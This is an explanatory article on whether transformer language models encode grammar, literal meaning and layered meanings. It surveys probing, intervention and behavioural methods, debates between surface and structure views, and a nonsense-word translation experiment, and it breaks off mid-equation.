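# Do language models learn enough about words, grammar and context to encode layered meaning?

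## What the question asks and how language models store text as numbers

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability for every word that could come next. Engineers train it on very large collections of writing, and for most of that training, predicting the next word is its only task. Researchers have spent about a decade looking inside such programs to find out how much information about language they contain. They look for grammar and word meaning, and also for meaning that is harder to pin down because people often mean more than their words state.

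Suppose someone unwraps a present and says "You shouldn't have". Grammatically, this is a negative sentence that leaves out the verb after "have". Literally, it tells the giver that doing something was wrong, or at least uncalled for. The context shows that the missing verb refers to buying the present, and it also makes the literal meaning an odd one to intend. The speaker is implying thanks. Now suppose the present is a scented candle, and a friend in the room knows that the speaker can't stand scented candles. The giver hears thanks and the friend hears a complaint, as the speaker intended.

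In this scene, "layered meaning" can refer to the linguistic levels of grammar, literal meaning and context, which every ordinary sentence has, including "The bus is late". It can also refer to multiple messages, where the same words convey two or more meanings, as the candle remark does for its two listeners. Puns, irony and allegory work this way, as does subtext, which is meaning that the writer intends but does not state. Understanding the second message usually depends on the linguistic levels. In the candle remark, a listener has to work out the missing verb before hearing the complaint. But a program could handle the grammar and literal meaning of every sentence in a newspaper and still not understand the jokes.

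### One phrase through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) follows the phrase "The man I saw yesterday" through Pythia-70M, a small open transformer made for research.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. This phrase gives five tokens, one per word. Each has a fixed number in the model's vocabulary, so the phrase becomes 510, 637, 309, 3047, 11066. Pythia-70M has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Later models have more: 128,256 for Llama 3, according to *TokEval* (2026), and 248,320 for Qwen3.5, according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026). The cuts need not follow grammar. GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into "ling",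 "u" and "istics", according to Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). The numbers have no meaning in themselves, so nothing about 637 connects "man" to "men".

The model then swaps each token number for a list of 512 numbers, which it learned in training. This list is the token's first hidden state. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer, and layers are the successive processing steps that update every hidden state. Pythia-70M has six layers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in full an open model of the same name, whose 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. To find where a model stores a property such as "plural" or "animal", researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of hidden states (particular weighted mixtures of all the numbers)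 rather than single numbers. A hidden state can store more features than it has numbers, which is called superposition.

Each layer makes two additions to the hidden state. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ comes from a mechanism called attention and $m_\ell$ from a small network that works on each token separately. Because layers add to the hidden state, what an early layer put there can last to the end, though a later addition can also cancel it.

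Attention is the only place where information passes from one token to another. The model multiplies each token's hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter lists, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update "yesterday", it compares the query of "yesterday" with the key of each of the five tokens, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns the five scores into positive weights $w$ that sum to 1. The output for token $j$ is then a weighted sum of the values:

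$$o_j = \sum_{i \le j} w_{ji}\, v_i .$$

Each layer does this several times in parallel with different matrices. Each parallel unit is called an attention head, and GPT-3 has 9,216 of them. A further step makes the scores depend on the distance between two tokens, which is one way word order affects the computation.

The phrase shows what attention is for. If the next word is a verb, it should be "is" rather than "are", because there is one man. But the model predicts the next word from the hidden state at "yesterday", three tokens after "man". Before testing anything, Solinsky and Pakhomov proposed a route for this information. In their proposal, the hidden state at "man" contains a feature for "singular", and an attention head gives "man" a high weight when it updates "yesterday". This copies the feature to "yesterday", where it eventually raises the scores of "is", "does" and "has". Even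 if the actual route is different, some information about "man" has to reach "yesterday" for the model to get the verb right, so a word's hidden state can also hold information about other words.

The sum above runs over $i \le j$, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at "bank" can therefore include information from "river" in "the river bank" but not in "the bank of the river", and the model does not revise that state after processing "river". Some models restrict attention further. In three out of every four layers of Olmo 3, a token can attend only to a window of 4,096 tokens. The last words of a joke often change how one reads the first. In a transformer, the new reading has to be encoded in the hidden states of the punchline or of whatever follows it, since those of the set-up are already fixed.

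After the last layer $L$ the model turns the hidden state into a prediction:

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big).$$

Here LN rescales the hidden state, and $W_U$ is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying $W_U$ by the rescaled state gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To write text, the program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

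### What training does and does not specify

Training begins with a model that does no better than chance. The model computes probabilities for the next token in a stretch of real text, and the training program compares them with the token that actually comes next. The usual measure of error is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. With logarithms to base 2, a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with probability 1/1,000 has a surprisal of about 10 bits. The program then slightly adjusts the numbers in the model's matrices in the direction that reduces the surprisal. The first stage of Olmo 3's training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

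Surprisals also add up neatly. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out:

$$p(x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots) = p(x_1)\; p(x_2 \mid x_1)\; p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \cdots$$

The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the surprisal of a sentence is the total of the surprisals of its tokens.

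The training text has no labels for nouns, subjects, thanks or irony, and the error depends only on how well the model predicts the next token. Any pressure towards grammar or meaning is therefore indirect. Information that "man" is singular lowers the surprisal of "is", and information that a remark was meant as thanks lowers the surprisal of a hug in the next sentence. But a cruder rule often lowers the error nearly as much. Making the verb agree with the nearest noun, for example, works for most English sentences but fails after "The keys to the cabinet". We can't tell from the training objective whether a model will learn grammar and meaning or cruder rules like this one.

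Chat models also go through later stages of training. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. Such data can include instruction about how to handle a request or a conversation, but it contains no diagrams of a sentence's grammar or lists of its meanings unless someone adds them.

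### Three ways to test a model

Researchers study what a model has learned in three main ways, which Millière classes as behavioural, probing and interventional. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles, uses almost the same scheme but includes interventions in a wider group of "mechanistic" methods.

The most common behavioural test uses minimal pairs, in which two sentences differ in one respect and only one is grammatical or fits a given reading. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 1,000 generated pairs for each of 67 contrasts in English. One pair is "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, or equivalently the lower total surprisal. The first three words are the same, so their surprisals cancel and the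 result depends almost entirely on the last word. The sentences need to be closely matched because each extra word adds surprisal and unusual words add more, so a long correct sentence could otherwise score worse than a short wrong one. A single pair is weak evidence, since a model that always gave "themselves" a higher probability than "herself" would pass this one. Even passing many pairs doesn't show how the model arrived at its preference.

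A probe is a small classifier or linear map trained to read a property from a model's hidden states. In the method described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a researcher runs labelled sentences through a trained model, collects the hidden states at one layer and trains the probe to predict the labels from them. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences that were not in its training data. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results, and outputs "plural" if the total exceeds a threshold and "singular" if it doesn't. The structural probe, a more ambitious version, recovers a whole sentence tree. Belinkov stresses that all probes are trained separately from the model and that the test doesn't involve the model's own predictions, so a successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information but not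 that the model uses it.

Interventions are meant to close that gap. Researchers change a hidden state, let the rest of the computation run, and check whether the output changes as predicted. Solinsky and Pakhomov, for instance, remove the features for "plural" from the hidden state of a plural subject and check whether the model then gives "is" a higher probability than "are". Activation patching, another kind of intervention, replaces a hidden state with the one computed for a different input. The prediction has to be specific because scrambling a hidden state will make almost any answer worse, so a drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence of what the state contained. A clean switch from plural to singular, with the rest of the sentence continuing sensibly, is much stronger evidence.

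### Encoded, used and expressed

These methods support three separate claims. A hidden state *encodes* a property if the property can be read from it. The model *uses* the property if the property influences the output. The model *expresses* the property if the property shows in the text the model writes.

Suppose that in one story Anna unwraps a scarf from her brother, and in another she finds that he has read her diary. Both stories continue: "You shouldn't have," she said, and. Because these words are identical, any relevant difference between the hidden states at "and" must have come from the earlier sentences through attention. If a probe trained on many such scenes can distinguish thanks from reproach at that point, the hidden state encodes the difference. If patching in the hidden state from the diary story makes "hugged" less likely in the scarf story, that is evidence that the model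 uses the difference. If the model continues the scarf story by writing that Anna hugged her brother, it expresses the thankful meaning in its output.

Each claim can hold without the next one. A probe may find a difference that has no effect on the output. An intervention may lower the probability of "hugged" from 30% to 20% but leave it the most likely word, so a reader would notice no change in the text. Expression is the easiest to observe and to overrate. Presents and hugs often appear together in writing, so a model could predict "hugged" from "unwrapped" alone, with nothing inside it that corresponds to *thanks*.

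The literature draws similar lines with other words. For He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, the number of the subject in "The keys to the cabinet" counts as "available" if a linear probe trained on the hidden state can recover it. It counts as "natively expressed" only if the model itself gives "are" a higher score than "is". *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) puts the contrast in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With $V$ for the right answer, $H$ for the hidden state and $Y$ for the model's answer,

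$$I_{\text{avail}} = I(V;H), \qquad I_{\text{used}} = I(V;Y), \qquad \eta = \frac{I_{\text{used}}}{I_{\text{avail}}}.$$

The ratio $\eta$ cannot exceed 1, because the model computes $Y$ from $H$ and computation can't add information about $V$ that $H$ lacked. "Used" has a different sense here, closer to expression. It means that the answer reflects the information, and measuring it involves no intervention.

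A low ratio is not always a fault. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) study models that take in images as well as text. They ask questions such as whether a picture contains a blue sphere, and the model must answer in one word. A "yes" can't also give the sphere's size or material, even if the hidden states contain that information.

Philosophers disagree about how much a system must do to count as *representing* something. Harding proposed in 2023 that the system has to use the information for the task at hand. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this ties each verdict to a single task, which makes it less general and so less explanatory. Millière also requires use, but adds that error must be possible, meaning that the hidden state must sometimes get the property wrong and the output must go wrong in a corresponding way.

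When a text carries two messages, each claim has to hold for both at once. If Anna had unwrapped the scented candle, a probe that detected thanks at "and" would not show whether the complaint was encoded there too. Expression is also harder to judge, because a text that spells out the complaint no longer conveys it as subtext.

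## Three answers to the question and the best case for each

Researchers disagree about how much models can learn about language from text, and their answers fall roughly into three groups. The first, which we can call the surface view, is that models learn patterns in text and nothing of what the text means. The structure view is that a model can't predict text well without learning grammar and a good deal of meaning. The mixed view is that models learn much of the structure of language, but unevenly, and still use crude shortcuts alongside better mechanisms. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

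### The surface view

The best-known argument for the surface view comes from two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for natural language understanding). They start from definitions. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, namely the intents that people use those forms to convey. They write it as a set of pairs,

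$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

where $E$ contains expressions and $I$ contains communicative intents. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. People get there by way of the expression's conventional meaning, the part that stays the same in every use, together with what they know about the situation and guess about the speaker. In "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera", a listener has to get from the emperor's name to a hand tucked inside a coat. In these terms, "You shouldn't have", said over a scented candle, is one expression with one conventional meaning and two intents.

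A language model's training text contains many linguistic expressions but none of the communicative intents behind them. Bender and Koller conclude that the model cannot learn the relation between the two, and that more text would not help because it would only add more expressions. They illustrate this with a story about an octopus.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. It gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. Small talk goes well, since chat about daily life mostly serves a social purpose and the replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents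 a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks how B gets on with it. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and couldn't build the catapult. But B often praised A's earlier messages about ropes and nails, so the octopus replies, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, though only because A reads meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus fails, because a useful answer has to connect the words to sticks and bears. When Bender and Koller gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the question as a prompt, it continued with "You're not going to get away with this!"

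The bear scene also tests reasoning and inventiveness, so Bender and Koller add two narrower cases. In one, a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub, with no data on what the programs do when they run, and then has to run one. In the other, a model learns from English text and, separately, from unlabelled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that both tests are absurdly unfair, and they argue that this is because the training data never links form to anything else.

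Bender and Koller accept that models pick up some grammar, such as agreement between subject and verb, and learn which words are similar. They also allow that BERT, a Google model from 2018 that learned to fill in missing words, has probably learned "something about meaning", in the way that syntax also reflects something about meaning. But they distrust high test scores, and two experiments from 2019 support that distrust. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but its score fell to chance when Niven and Kao added negated versions of the questions, which made the words that had given away the answers useless. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another largely by how many words they share. On sentences designed to defeat this shortcut, it did much worse than guessing.

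*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mostly about the costs and risks of ever larger language models, but people remember it for describing a model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings together bits of language by probability and "without any reference to meaning". The paper argues that readers supply the coherence of a model's text. When people read, they automatically build a partial picture of the writer, including what the writer believes and wants, even if there is no writer. This is probably the hardest challenge to the idea that a model can pack several meanings into a few words, because it applies even to output that works perfectly. On this account, if a model writes a good pun, both meanings are only in the reader's head.

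Some current sceptics go further and deny that models learn grammar properly. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, quote two groups of them at length and disagree with both. Bolhuis and colleagues call language models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic models of strings of words, whereas human language comes from a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures. Murphy and colleagues grant that models capture statistical regularities but say that they "fail to capture fundamental principles of linguistic structure". These claims are easier to refute than Bender and Koller's. Evidence from a probe or an intervention that a model has learned real grammar would count against Bolhuis and Murphy, but Bender and Koller could accept it without changing their argument.

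### The structure view

The structure view goes back to the 1950s, when the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth tied the meaning of a word to the contexts it appears in. "Tea" and "coffee" both appear after "a cup of" and near "milk", but only "tea" often appears near "leaves". Someone who knew all such contexts would know a lot about tea without ever drinking it. Harris also proposed finding the boundaries between parts of words from how predictable each sound is after the previous ones, which is similar to how programs learn to split text into tokens today.

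Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, describe learning to predict as a kind of compression. Their example is the number 3227/555, which begins 5.8144144144. One could memorise the digits one by one, or notice that the block 144 repeats for ever after the 8. The pattern takes far less room than a long list of digits, and it also gives the millionth decimal place (a 4) without more division. Futrell and Mahowald think that grammar is a pattern of this sort. A category such as "plural subject" summarises an enormous number of remembered phrases and also covers phrases that nobody has written yet, so training a system to predict puts pressure on it to learn the category.

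An experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, which Futrell and Mahowald describe, comes close to testing this directly. The researchers trained models on English-like text in which every verb stood right next to its subject, so the text fit the rule "agree with the nearest noun" as well as it fit "agree with the subject". They then tested the models on sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", where the two rules call for different verbs. The models preferred "is", which agrees with the subject. That is hard to explain if a model only stores which words occur together.

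The fullest case about meaning, rather than grammar, comes from Piantadosi and Hill (2022). *Meaning without reference in large language models* rejects the assumption that meaning depends on reference, the connection between a word and things in the world. Nobody can point to an object called "justice", and a perpetual motion machine can't exist, yet people reason about both. Even for ordinary objects, reference seems to matter less than one might think. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or consist of a barcode. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so acquaintance with them can't fix the word's meaning. In every case, though, you pay for the stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. The concept gets its meaning from its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and it changes when they do. Once people could pay by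 credit card, everyone knew without being told that they could buy stamps that way.

Philosophers call this conceptual role theory. If it is right, text is a rich source of evidence about meaning, because the people who wrote it had the concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning meaning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a result from physics showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from repeated measurements of a single quantity. Text may be a thin record of thought, but that alone doesn't determine how much a learner can recover from it.

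Colour is their most concrete example. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that a model trained only on text had recovered the main relations among colours. Patel and Pavlick reported the same year that models given a few examples connecting words to the world could line up the rest of their structure with it. If that holds more widely, the octopus may need someone to show it a coconut and a rope, rather than to teach it the meaning of English from the start.

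Piantadosi and Hill apply the same reasoning to intention. A model converts internal states into words, and if those states have conceptual roles, then the words express something. They also think large models probably do some implicit planning when they write. They conclude that one can tell what a model means only by looking at how its internal states relate to each other, not by looking at its training data or design.

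In their reply to the responses published with their article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Futrell and Mahowald argue that learning the statistics of strings doesn't rule out learning language. They found the opposite argument in many of the responses. According to that argument, language is a system of structures, and Noam Chomsky showed in 1957 that the statistics of strings can't account for grammar. His evidence was that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse had ever occurred, yet only the first is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald answer that Chomsky was talking about simple models that predict each word from the few before it. They add that children learn from sound, and nobody concludes that children can only represent sounds. A system can also produce probabilities and still have hierarchical structure inside, as probabilistic grammars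 do.

Futrell and Mahowald are less impressed by some of the sceptics' tests. One test, cited by Murphy and colleagues, gives the model two meanings for "glart", a kind of alien and the act of pleasing, and asks whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, who are professional linguists, weren't sure of the answer, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave the one the test's designers wanted.

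They don't claim that models work just like people. They write that a model's internal analysis of a sentence can be wrong, and that it doesn't always generalise as a person would. In the original article they declined to say whether models understand language. In the reply they say it has become hard to maintain that the leading models don't understand it at all.

### The mixed view

In 2024 Mahowald and several colleagues also drew a distinction that has become central to the mixed view, between formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, and functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people think. In the human brain, the areas that process language are largely separate from the ones that do these other things,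 so there is no strong reason to expect a model that masters formal competence to gain functional competence automatically. Understanding the candle remark takes formal competence to handle the missing verb, and functional competence to remember what the speaker thinks of scented candles and notice that the giver doesn't know.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey by two philosophers, warns against reasoning too quickly in either direction. It describes a "redescription fallacy", which is to infer that a model only predicts tokens from the fact that it was trained to predict them. The training task shaped the model but doesn't describe what the model ended up doing. In the other direction, a good test score is weak evidence of ability if small changes in wording make it drop sharply. A bad score can also mislead, since a model may fail for reasons unrelated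 to the ability being tested.

Millière and Buckner give a good example of how hard it is to test what language models can do. Researchers wanted to know whether transformers can combine familiar parts in new ways, so they built artificial datasets and left certain combinations out of the training data. The models were nearly perfect when a word they had seen only as a subject appeared as an object. They failed almost completely when the sentences needed a new structure, such as a longer chain of phrases like "the cup on the table in the kitchen". This seemed to show that models can put new words into familiar structures but can't build new structures. Later work traced part of the failure to accidental features of the format in which the models had to answer, and the models did much better once those features were removed. Millière and Buckner say that researchers still disagree about how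 to interpret the findings.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives a more detailed account of what a model might have learned. It treats understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguishes three tiers, each with its own kind of mechanism.

Conceptual understanding is the lowest tier. A model has it when a single feature connects the many ways one thing can appear. Their example is a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active when text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages and under many descriptions, and when the input was a picture of the bridge. It reached its highest values only for that bridge. The feature also influenced the model's output. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the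 model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts, for instance that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and updates them as things change. Principled understanding is the highest level, where the model no longer relies on separate facts because it has found a compact mechanism that connects them. For example, a model could learn how to add instead of memorising the answers to ten thousand sums. Some small networks have switched from memorising to using a general method during training, a change known as grokking. For a long time the network seems only to memorise its training examples. Then it suddenly starts getting new ones right, and its internal workings usually become simpler at the same time.

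This is a mixed view because the higher tiers don't replace the cruder mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models differ from people in using many different mechanisms in parallel. The same model can recite a memorised passage, finish a stock phrase from the frequency of word sequences, and use a concept that it has really learned. They therefore think it's more useful to ask which mechanisms handle a particular task in a particular model, and a mistake to ask where language models in general belong on the scale. A correct answer can come from a mechanism that will fail on the next example, and you can't tell from the answer alone. A model might explain a famous pun because the explanation appeared many times in its training data, and then miss a new one, even though it has features for both senses of the word.

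This account is probably the closest to how most people who study the insides of models now think. It is also the easiest to defend after the fact, because almost any combination of successes and failures is consistent with "uneven and by mixed means". To be more than a description, it has to predict which mechanism will operate and what kind of mistake that mechanism will cause.

### Reference to the world and relations among words

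Some of the disagreement is about the word "meaning" rather than about models. Bender and Koller would describe the octopus in much the same way as Piantadosi and Hill: it knows that "coconut" goes with "rope" and behaves a bit like "mango", but it can't pick out a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill say that it lacks part of the concept, such as what a coconut looks like. They count the rest as meaning, but Bender and Koller don't, because they define meaning as a connection to something outside language. Measuring a model's hidden states won't show which definition is right.

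People can also use their definition of understanding to reinterpret evidence that seems to contradict their view. Bender and Koller discuss translation programs that learn from separate texts in two languages, without translated sentences to connect them. They write that if such programs became as good as those that learn from real translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that one could instead conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

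Most people who mention the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy have had no contact with either. They can still refer to them because they belong to a community that has long used these names. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a proposal by Mandelkern and Linzen that a model trained on that community's writing may inherit reference in the same way. Millière and Buckner point out that in Saul Kripke's original theory, a speaker has to intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they got it from, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. They also find problems for the other side. Ned Block, one of the philosophers who developed conceptual role theory, held that a concept's role includes its links to perception and action, which a text model doesn't have in any straightforward sense.

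Linguists have a similar disagreement about what a language is. Bolhuis and colleagues argue that it is a system in the human mind, so we can't learn much about it from a model that works differently. Grindrod replies in *Modelling Language* (2024) that a language is also public and shared by a community, like its conventions, and that a language model can be a good scientific model of this shared language, even if it learns in a way that no child does.

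Bender and Koller's argument is also narrower than people often assume. It covers only systems that learn from form alone. They accepted from the start that other data could supply some meaning, and that even the unit tests in GitHub's code might, since these pair a program's inputs with the outputs it should give. Today's chat models have usually also learned from images, human ratings and the results of running code, so the argument applies to them less directly. Their bear example has also lost some of its force. Current chatbots give sensible advice about sticks and bears, whereas Bender and Koller expected a system that had learned only from form to break down at about this point. The improvement may come from the additional kinds of training or from the great amount of human writing about bears.

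Much of this can stay unsettled for layered meaning. Whether a hidden state distinguishes thanks from a complaint doesn't depend on whether the word "candle" refers to candles. Intention is harder to set aside, because if models have no intentions, they can't produce subtext in the strict sense, even if readers find it. Experiments can still show whether a model encoded the second meaning and used it to choose its words.

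### Where the predictions differ

The views imply different experimental results on six points. Their proponents haven't stated a prediction for every point, so some of those given here are inferences from their arguments.

If models store only surface statistics about which words go together, their abilities should disappear when researchers replace familiar words, for example with nonsense words or invented languages. On the structure view, many of those abilities should survive. On the mixed view, models should still handle common constructions but fail on rare or deeply nested ones.

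*Do probes show knowledge?* Bender and Koller themselves cite findings that probes can detect grammar, so their dispute with their opponents is about what a successful probe proves. The hidden states may contain an organised record of the grammar, or the probe may have combined loosely related clues into an answer. The structure view depends on the record being there, and sceptics have reason to ask how much the probe itself contributed to the result.

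*Does the model use what it encodes?* Someone who thinks that models use grammar to predict words should expect that changing the encoded number of a subject will change the verb to match, with few other effects. A sceptic would expect little effect, or general damage to the output. If several mechanisms work in parallel, the effect could be real but partial, because another mechanism still favours the original verb form. Millière and Buckner suggest a further test using the model's mistakes. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If its hidden state also encodes the subject as plural, and changing that to singular corrects the verb, this is some evidence that the model had encoded the wrong number rather than no number.

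*Are words bound to roles?* "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a model that only registers the topic can't tell them apart. Recording which word fills which role is called role binding. Critics of neural networks have raised this problem since 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that such networks either can't do it or can do it only by imitating a system of symbols. Implausible sentences, such as "the mouse chased the cat", help show whether a model binds roles reliably, because a model that relies on associations instead should tend to take the cat to be the chaser. If a model uses both, its reading might depend on how implausible the sentence is.

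*Do levels and readings coexist?* A hidden state may have to encode grammar, literal meaning and context at once, and sometimes two readings of the same words as well. None of the three camps says much about holding two readings, but training on prediction gives a model some incentive to keep both open. Suppose an ambiguous phrase has two equally likely continuations, one for each reading. A model that gives each a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit whichever one comes. A model that gives one of them 999/1,000 and the other 1/1,000 has a surprisal of nearly 0 half the time and about 10 bits the other half, which averages about 5 bits. This incentive lasts only while the choice of reading affects the text to come. In most ambiguous sentences, a later word shows which reading is right, and the model can drop the other. A pun needs both readings to last to the end, and it's less clear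 that ordinary training rewards that.

A four-line poem or a one-line joke is a severe test because a few words have to satisfy every requirement, with no room to explain. If the surface view is right, models should do well when they can adapt a familiar joke and badly when they can't. If the structure view is right, they should produce new wordings in which the same word serves both meanings. If the mixed view is right, they may be much better at explaining double meanings than at writing them. Readers' opinions can't settle this on their own, since readers may be supplying the meaning themselves, as Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue. Stronger evidence would come from removing the second meaning from the model's hidden states before it chooses its words, and checking whether it still makes the joke.

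## How much meaning word order and function words carry on their own

In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) tested what models can still work out from a text without its content words. They replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and most adverbs in English texts with nonsense and asked models to translate the result back into English. They kept the word order, endings such as "-ed", and function words such as "the", "of", "he" and "with".

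In 1903 the schoolmaster Andrew Ingraham published the sentence "The gostak distims the doshes." Its main words are invented, but a reader can tell from the grammar that there are several doshes, that one can distim them, and that a gostak does so. The sentence could still be about a cat and some mice or a plumber and some taps. The dispute is over whether a whole passage of such sentences narrows the meaning much further.

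### Grammar as a clue to word meaning

People use grammar to guess what a new word means. In 1957 Roger Brown showed young children a picture of hands kneading confetti in a bowl. Children who heard about "sibbing" took the word for an action, those who heard "any sib" took it for a substance, and those who heard "a sib" took it for an object. Lila Gleitman later argued that children learn many verbs partly from the kinds of sentence they appear in, which she called syntactic bootstrapping. This could help children learn verbs like "want" and "think", which describe things they can't see but occur in different sentences from "push".

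In a 1999 experiment by Gillette and colleagues, adults guessed which verb a mother had just said to her child. They were right 15% of the time when given silent videos and 51.7% of the time when given only the grammar of her sentences. Verbs like "see" and "want" were among the hardest to guess from video and the easiest from grammar.

Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, looked for the same pattern in small models trained on about 10 million tokens of speech to children. In one version of the training text, they shuffled the words of each sentence. In another, they kept the grammar but replaced the content words around each verb with random ones. Shuffling did more harm to the models' ability to predict the right verb, while replacing content words did more harm for nouns. This suggests that the verb result isn't simply due to shuffling destroying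 more information.

In construction grammar, a theory that the linguist Adele Goldberg set out in 1995, sentence patterns have meanings of their own. "Sneeze" normally takes no object, but English speakers understand "He sneezed the napkin off the table". The pattern itself means that someone causes something to go somewhere.

Both ideas explain how grammar can convey general meanings such as causing, giving or thinking, but neither gives reason to expect it to convey much more. In "He lorped it on the molp", "lorped" could mean "put", "hung" or "stacked", and the molp could be almost anything.

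### The nonsense-word experiment

Lupyan and Yang used a program to split each content word into a stem and an ending, and replaced the stem with a random English-like string. "A boy walked into a store" became "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe". Within a passage, they always replaced the same word with the same string. They left punctuation, capital letters and numerals unchanged. They prompted the model to ignore any resemblance to real words and to guess specific words instead of writing "something" or "someone".

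The main test had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 translate 150 passages, 50 each from podcast transcripts, screenplays and fiction. To score a translation, Lupyan and Yang used another OpenAI model to turn it and the original into lists of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. Scores averaged 0.59 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.99. Because any two podcast transcripts are somewhat alike, they also compared each translation with a random original of the same genre. That gave 0.43, so GPT-5.1 recovered a good deal that was specific to the passage.

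An example helps in interpreting the 0.59. One original sentence describes an old mare grazing in a sunny hillside pasture, wandering as if the grass were always better elsewhere. Given enough surrounding nonsense text, the model wrote about a young person playing near a path and running about, as if what was underfoot might not be as good as something else. This translation scored 0.64. It kept the structure of the comparison but lost the horse, the grass and the sunshine. Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that scores in the middle range don't distinguish a translation with the right gist and wrong details from one with the wrong gist and a few right details.

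Memory explains some of the best results. The 0.99 was for an excerpt from *Great Expectations*, which the model had certainly seen in training. To test how much memory matters, Lupyan and Yang compared nine pairs of passages. Both passages in a pair were on the same topic, but one came from a source in the training data and the other from an unpublished student essay. The average was 0.69 for the passages from the training data and 0.61 for the student essays. The difference was not statistically reliable, though a test with only nine pairs could easily fail to detect a real difference.

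The essays were also partly familiar to the model. In the highest-scoring one, at 0.92, the model correctly translated "Wourge Phrear-gwurr" as a man called Chow. It couldn't have worked out that name from grammar alone. The essay was about a film whose main character is Chow Mo-wan, and the model had probably read about the film. The hyphen in the nonsense name may have helped.

Lupyan and Yang then removed more of the text. Translations got worse when they also replaced auxiliary verbs such as "must", when they replaced prepositions as well, when they put everything in lower case and removed the numerals, and when they removed all punctuation except full stops. Replacing every content word with "BLANK" made no difference on average, even though it hides which words are repeated, but it made the results more variable. Some passages became unrecoverable, while others came out much better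 than before.

A short calculation helps to explain these results. Let $s$ be the nonsense text and $w$ a possible English original. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(w \mid s) \propto p(s \mid w)\, p(w).$$

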